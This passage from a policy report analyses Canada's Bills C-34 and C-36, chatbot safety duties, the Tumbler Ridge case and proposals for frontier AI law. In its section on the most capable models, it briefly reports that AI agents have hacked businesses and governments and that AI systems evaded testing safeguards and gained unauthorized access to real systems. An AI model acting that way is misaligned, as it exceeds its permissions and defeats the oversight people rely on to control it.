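| Fine for the gravest offences | $25 million (5% would be $100,000) | $20 billion |

Solomon has talked of "billions of dollars in fines", but only some of the largest companies in the world have enough revenue to face them. A $2 billion penalty would require annual revenue of about $67 billion, and a $2 billion fine would require $40 billion. The penalty ceiling covers all the breaches found in one investigation, so the Commission could not reach billions by adding up penalties for small breaches. It could not impose a penalty on a company that showed due diligence, or that was complying with an approved certification programme covering the rule it broke.

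A small firm's maximum penalty is five times its revenue, which would be ruinous, but the regulator must consider the firm's ability to pay. The bill also states that penalties are meant to promote compliance, not to punish. Solomon's figure fairly describes the most a technology giant could owe, but it is a poor guide to what any company will actually pay.

### What C-34 would require of chatbots

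Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers AI systems that converse with the public in Canada over the internet, in a human-like way and with answers their makers have not fully scripted. The system must also be able to simulate a sustained relationship with a user, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy. The definition depends on what the system can do, not what its maker intends, so a general assistant like ChatGPT should meet it as easily as an app that sells virtual companions. A model that a company uses only internally would not meet it, nor would one that runs entirely on someone's own computer.

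A chatbot that meets the definition would come under the law only if it has more users than a threshold the cabinet has yet to set, or if the cabinet designates it because it poses a significant risk of harm. The cabinet could also exempt systems that serve only certain purposes, which might exclude a shop's customer service bot. Geist (2026) thought the chatbot rules were consistent with emerging standards elsewhere but criticized the uncertainty about whom they cover. The criticism is fair, especially for smaller companion apps, which could be riskier than the big assistants but may have too few users to be covered automatically.

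The operator of a regulated chatbot would have three main safety duties. It would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates any of seven kinds of harmful content, including content that sexually victimizes children, incites violence or promotes terrorism. It would need emergency measures for users in crisis. It would also have to reduce the risk that the chatbot behaves harmfully. According to an overview on Mondaq (2026), such behaviour includes encouraging suicide or serious violence, and using "manipulative engagement techniques" to build an attachment that draws a user away from other people or reality.

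The bill's list of content covers material that induces a child to self-harm but has no equivalent for adults. Without the rule on behaviour, the bill might not have covered a chatbot that encouraged an adult to die by suicide.

Crisis measures may prove harder to apply. The bill does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content, but a company can hardly intervene in a crisis that its system hasn't detected. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with a chatbot. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when operators should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. Operators would also have to report their own criteria for contacting the police (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026). Neither requirement by itself obliges a company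 to contact the police.

Chatbot operators would also have to build in child-protection features set by regulation, let users flag harmful content, and publish a digital safety plan showing how they meet their duties. Social media services that carry realistic AI-made images and audio would have to label them, but operators of the chatbots that generate them would not. The bill would let the government bar people under 16 from having accounts on social media services it specifies, unless the Commission exempts a service for having adequate safeguards.

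The Commission could inspect operators, order them to comply and impose penalties. Fasken's *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for offences such as defying an order at the greater of $20 million or 5 percent of global revenue. A user harmed by a chatbot would be in a weaker position than the woman who was refused a loan. She could make a submission to the Commission about the operator's safety measures, but the bill's formal complaint process covers only sexual content involving children and intimate images shared without consent, and only on social media.

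Critics complain that C-34 leaves about 50 decisions for later, including central ones such as the user thresholds, the design features for children and which services the age limit covers. Geist called this a "trust us" approach. Critics said much the same about AIDA in 2022, though C-34 at least describes the harms it targets in some detail.

### Who would enforce the bills

Both bills depend on a regulator that does not exist yet. C-34 would create the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, and C-36 would rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada and give it the Privacy Commissioner's authority over businesses. The Privacy Commissioner would continue to oversee only federal institutions.

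Critics of the transfer, including the digital rights group OpenMedia, former British Columbia privacy commissioner David Loukidelis, and Geist, are concerned about independence. The Privacy Commissioner is an officer of Parliament, whereas the cabinet would appoint all five members of the new Commission and choose which of them leads on privacy. Fasken points out that the Commission would report through a minister and that the change would take private-sector privacy out of Parliament's oversight.

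Solomon argues that the Commission would be at arm's length from the government, as the Government of Canada (2026) described it when he tabled the bill. The government also argues that a single body would handle overlapping problems more coherently. Age checks, for example, protect children by collecting information about everyone.

The members would serve full-time "during good behaviour", and the cabinet could remove them only for cause, so a minister could not fire them over an unwelcome ruling. But the Commission would have to consult the minister when it writes guidance on how it enforces the privacy law, including how it decides to open cases. It would also have to weigh economic growth, competition and innovation in its decisions. If Solomon's portfolio kept responsibility for the law, the minister whose job is to promote AI would have a say in how the regulator polices AI companies.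 AIDA's critics raised the same concern about the industry department.

Merging the two jobs would also remove an outside check. C-36 would repeal the section of C-34, as introduced, on consulting the Privacy Commissioner. The Commission would have to consider privacy rights when it set rules for age checks, but the privacy specialists it consulted would be its own colleagues. Coherence is a reasonable argument for the merger, but the government could have had most of that benefit by requiring two independent regulators to work together.

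### Where the bills stand

According to Fasken, C-34 was at second reading in June 2026 and the House had not yet sent it to a committee. C-36 had also reached second reading, but Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) showed no debate, votes or committee study by July, and Parliament still listed it at that stage in August. Gowling WLG expected the second-reading debate to begin in the fall, after the House returned on 21 September.

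Even if C-36 passed first, its privacy rules could not take effect before the provisions that give the Commission its privacy role, and those cannot take effect until C-34 is law and the Commission exists. If C-34 died, PIPEDA would remain in force until Parliament amended C-36 or passed something else. The government separated privacy from AI after C-27 failed, but it has now tied privacy to online safety, which is at least as contentious.

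Even after passage, the rules would take effect only on dates chosen by the cabinet. The cabinet would also appoint the Commission's members and write many of the regulations, and the Commission would have to hire staff and draft its guidance. Estimates of when the rules would apply range from 2028 to about 2030. Geist expected years of implementation work and possibly court challenges, which makes the later date plausible.

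## The case for a binding AI law, and the replies

Even if Parliament passes both bills, most companies outside fields such as medicine will have no legal duty to test an AI system before selling it or to tell the government when one causes serious harm. Critics who want a binding law disagree about what it should cover. Geist would start with disclosure, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worries mainly about the most capable models.

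### Transparency

Geist agrees with Solomon on a good deal and accepts the decision not to copy the European Union's AI Act, but he found the absence of clear transparency requirements "harder to understand". He has proposed an AI Transparency Act that would require disclosure of where companies use AI, which works they trained it on, and what user information governments and police demand. He considers transparency the most practical and widely supported place to start.

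A car sale in Toronto shows what the first of those duties could do. In May 2026 a man asked a dealership about selling back his car. A chatbot called Quinn, which never indicated that it was not human, texted him an offer of $27,162.79 and set up a meeting. A sales consultant then phoned to explain that Quinn was a chatbot, that it had made the offer in error, and that the dealership would pay $20,000 at most. The dealership honoured the original offer after the man went to the media. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a government discussion paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, describes the case.

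Champagne's amendments to AIDA would have required Quinn, a dealership's sales bot, to disclose that it was an AI system. C-34 targets chatbots that deceptively pose as human, but it probably doesn't cover Quinn, which is unlikely to have enough users or to simulate a relationship.

According to Global News' *Europe’s new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?*, the European Union has since 2 August 2026 required AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes to carry labels. The disclosure rule does not apply where the use of AI is obvious. The EU also makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content on an official template, which is less than the list of works Geist wants.

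Ottawa has not rejected any of this. It consulted the public on AI transparency from 23 July to 23 September 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists five areas where the government might act: AI-generated content, interactions with AI, information about systems, serious incidents, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. But the government has left open whether it will go further. It worries that people will ignore notices they see everywhere, or assume that anything without a label is real. It also worries that disclosing training data could expose trade secrets, and it notes that there is little evidence so far on whether foreign labelling laws work.

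These are good objections to labelling every use of AI. They are much weaker against a rule that a chatbot must not pass for a person, which the dealership could have met with one sentence at the start of the conversation. Disclosing training data is harder, because a useful disclosure would have to be detailed enough for a songwriter to find her own songs.

Disclosure also can't fix everything. Between January 2024 and March 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals issued 132 decisions in which a party had cited a fictitious case, and in 96 of them the court found or inferred that AI had invented it. Most of the people who cited those cases presumably knew they were using AI.

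### Hiring software and police

Geist also argues that some risks go beyond privacy and online safety, and that more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute will not solve them. His examples are automated hiring decisions and police use of AI.

Suppose a supermarket chain in Manitoba uses software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. The software marks people down for gaps in their work history, which hurts women who took time off to raise children. One of them applies and hears nothing back.

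C-36 would probably not help her, because the chain is provincially regulated and screening its own applicants is not usually a commercial activity. The bill could govern how the software company handles her application, because that company is engaged in commerce. But the duty to explain a decision would most naturally fall on the employer that used the software to make it.

The disclosure rules that could help her in Ontario or Quebec do not apply in Manitoba. She could still complain of discrimination under human rights law, but she would first have to suspect that the software was biased. The government raised this problem when it argued for AIDA. Champagne's amendments would have classed hiring software as a high-impact system and required the companies responsible to look for biased output before anyone complained.

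The best reply is constitutional, since provinces regulate most workplaces and Ontario has shown that they can write their own rules. That is a good reason for Ottawa not to regulate supermarkets as employers, but it does not settle whether Ottawa should regulate the software. Vendors sell the software across provincial borders, which is why AIDA relied on the federal power over trade.

The rules for police use of AI have a similar gap, but AIDA would have done little to fill it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledges that facial recognition can produce more false matches for some demographic groups. C-36 governs businesses, while the federal police come under the Privacy Act, which the government is still reviewing, and provincial and municipal forces answer mainly to provincial law. Even the amended AIDA would have put duties only on the vendors that sell to police,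 so limiting what officers do with these tools would require a law written for police.

Many rights advocates did not want AIDA back. Citizen Lab had urged the government to consider withdrawing the bill that contained it. The roughly 160 people who protested the 2025 consultation wanted human rights and civil liberties groups to have a say in whatever came next.

The government can point to narrower laws that Parliament recently passed. Bill C-16 covers sexualized deepfakes made without consent, and Bill C-25 covers AI-enabled misinformation in elections. They show that Ottawa can legislate on a specific harm more easily than on AI in general, but neither would help the woman in Manitoba.

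### Tumbler Ridge and voluntary standards

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people: the shooter's mother and 11-year-old brother at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The shooter then died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous summer for discussions of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the company's safety staff wanted to alert police after the ban, but the company decided against it. The shooter later used a second account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes a September investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which found far more violent material in the two accounts than had been publicly known. OpenAI declined to answer the magazine's questions, including whether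 its systems had ever flagged the second account.

Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this, according to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia has also sued in California, alleging that the company failed to warn police.

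OpenAI says it has since become better at detecting people who repeatedly break its rules and has adopted a stricter protocol for referring users to police. It says it would refer the first account to police if it discovered that account today. The federal government said the magazine's findings raised "serious questions" about the company.

For critics of voluntary standards, the case is close to decisive. When Canada joined an international AI safety declaration in November, one critic's answer to how well such standards work was "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

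A clear legal duty to report serious threats would probably have led OpenAI to warn the police months before the attack, since some of its staff already wanted to send a warning and the company now says it would. Whether the police could then have prevented the shooting is unknown.

Tumbler Ridge is a better argument for a specific reporting rule than for a general AI law. AIDA could not have applied to companies before 2027, and it would have required them to report harm from a system to a federal official, not to report a dangerous user to the police. C-34 as introduced does not by itself require chatbot operators to contact the police either.

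Such a rule would have drawbacks. Shortly before the government introduced C-34, Geist warned that mandatory reporting could turn AI companies into "surveillance arms of the state". A company that faces a penalty for missing a threat will report too many people, including novelists and teenagers who are angry but harmless. Geist prefers transparency, consistent standards and liability for companies that break their own policies. But such liability only works if the policies are good. OpenAI said its new protocol would catch the first account, which suggests that the old one did not require a referral. If so, the company may not have broken its own policy. A duty limited to serious and specific threats to life would meet much of Geist's objection, though someone at the company would still have to judge which threats are serious.

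### The most capable models

The argument for binding rules on frontier AI has become stronger in 2026. Scott (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that AI agents have tried to hack businesses and governments, and that some have succeeded. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Canadian AI pioneer, have called for developers to disclose what their models can do, follow common standards, and monitor and report on their systems.

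Carney seems to share much of their concern. In September, he and the leaders of 19 other countries issued a statement at the United Nations warning that AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems. The statement urged UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

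At home, the government has responded mostly with money and research. It is giving the Canadian AI Safety Institute another $50 million. Solomon says the institute works on testing and evaluating models, how companies release them, and incident reporting. The institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model or report an incident.

Ottawa is also funding Bengio's attempt to build an AI that, by design, cannot go rogue. The Canadian Press reported in *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026) that Solomon has cited the $150 million in funding as proof that Canada is playing a "very leading" role, although Jäger attributes the sum to Canada and Germany together. The research could matter more than any Canadian statute, but it does not address the models that companies are releasing in the meantime.

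On 13 October Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. Their two institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, risks and testing methods, and the governments will share sensitive information through intelligence channels and work on compatible standards. Joint testing is less certain, since the governments promise only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

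The most ambitious proposal is the Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on testing models, deciding how companies release them, and reporting incidents. Carney and Solomon modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body sets standards for the world's financial system but relies on national regulators to enforce them, using powers their legislatures gave them. If the new board worked the same way, Canada would need a regulator with legal power over frontier developers, and neither bill creates one.

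### The Paris declaration

Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, alongside Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

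As a signatory, Canada agreed to:

- help build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks
- publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format
- ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation
- share information about serious incidents
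- offer whistleblowers confidential channels, without fear of legal or professional retaliation

Governments also recognized a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to have ways to shut them down.

The declaration sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on acceptable risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott found it unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power.

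That criticism is fair, but the promise of strict compliance is stronger than it looks. To ensure that developers comply with safety standards under a national authority's oversight, Canada needs an authority with the power to oversee them. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation would probably take legislation too. If Ottawa intends to keep the commitments it signed, its critics have a good argument for a frontier AI law.

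### What a light frontier law can require

California and New York have shown that a binding AI law can be short. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California | New York | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers must publish one | Developers with over US$500 million in annual revenue must publish one | No duty |
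| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Voluntary code recommends that developers keep a database |
| Maximum penalty | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million for a first violation | None |

California also requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Neither state requires companies to submit models for testing before release, so critics who want mandatory testing would need a stricter law than either state's.

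A Canadian version would avoid most of the problems that Solomon worries about. If it used New York's revenue threshold, it would exempt the small firms that make up most of Canada's technology sector. The largest developers already write these documents for California, and the EU requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Canada could accept the same paperwork, which is roughly the purpose of coordinating with other countries. Washington might still retaliate, even though two American states have already adopted such rules.

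The benefit would be modest too. Anyone in Ottawa can already read the safety frameworks that companies publish for California. Incident reports would be more valuable, because companies send them to California's emergency services office and have no duty to send them to Canada.

The government worries mainly that companies may keep quiet about incidents if mandatory reports expose them to lawsuits. It cites aviation, where a voluntary, confidential system shields people who report from most liability and has made flying safer. It also notes that health, transport and consumer product regulators already collect incident reports. Both points are relevant to how Parliament writes a reporting law. It could require reports of the most serious incidents, keep those reports confidential, and leave near misses to a voluntary system.

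### Parties and public opinion

None of the opposition parties has made a successor to AIDA its main demand in the committee exchanges on Solomon's plans. The Bloc Québécois came closest when Ste-Marie asked him directly whether he would introduce one. Conservative MPs have pressed him on the tax agency's chatbot and on whether data centres should have to disclose their energy and water use. Those questions suggest that the party wants accountability, but they do not commit it to an AI law, and it fought hard over the penalties in C-27. When that bill was dying, the New Democrats' Brian Masse cared more about saving its privacy work than its AI part.

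The polling the government cites shows that Canadians worry about privacy, job losses, false information and the environmental footprint of AI, but it is weak evidence for any particular law. Someone who fears losing her job to AI may want retraining or a ban on layoffs, and none of the proposals above offers either. In late October, Geist (2026) noted in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280* that the House and Senate were both starting hearings on major digital bills, so MPs may soon have to take clearer positions.
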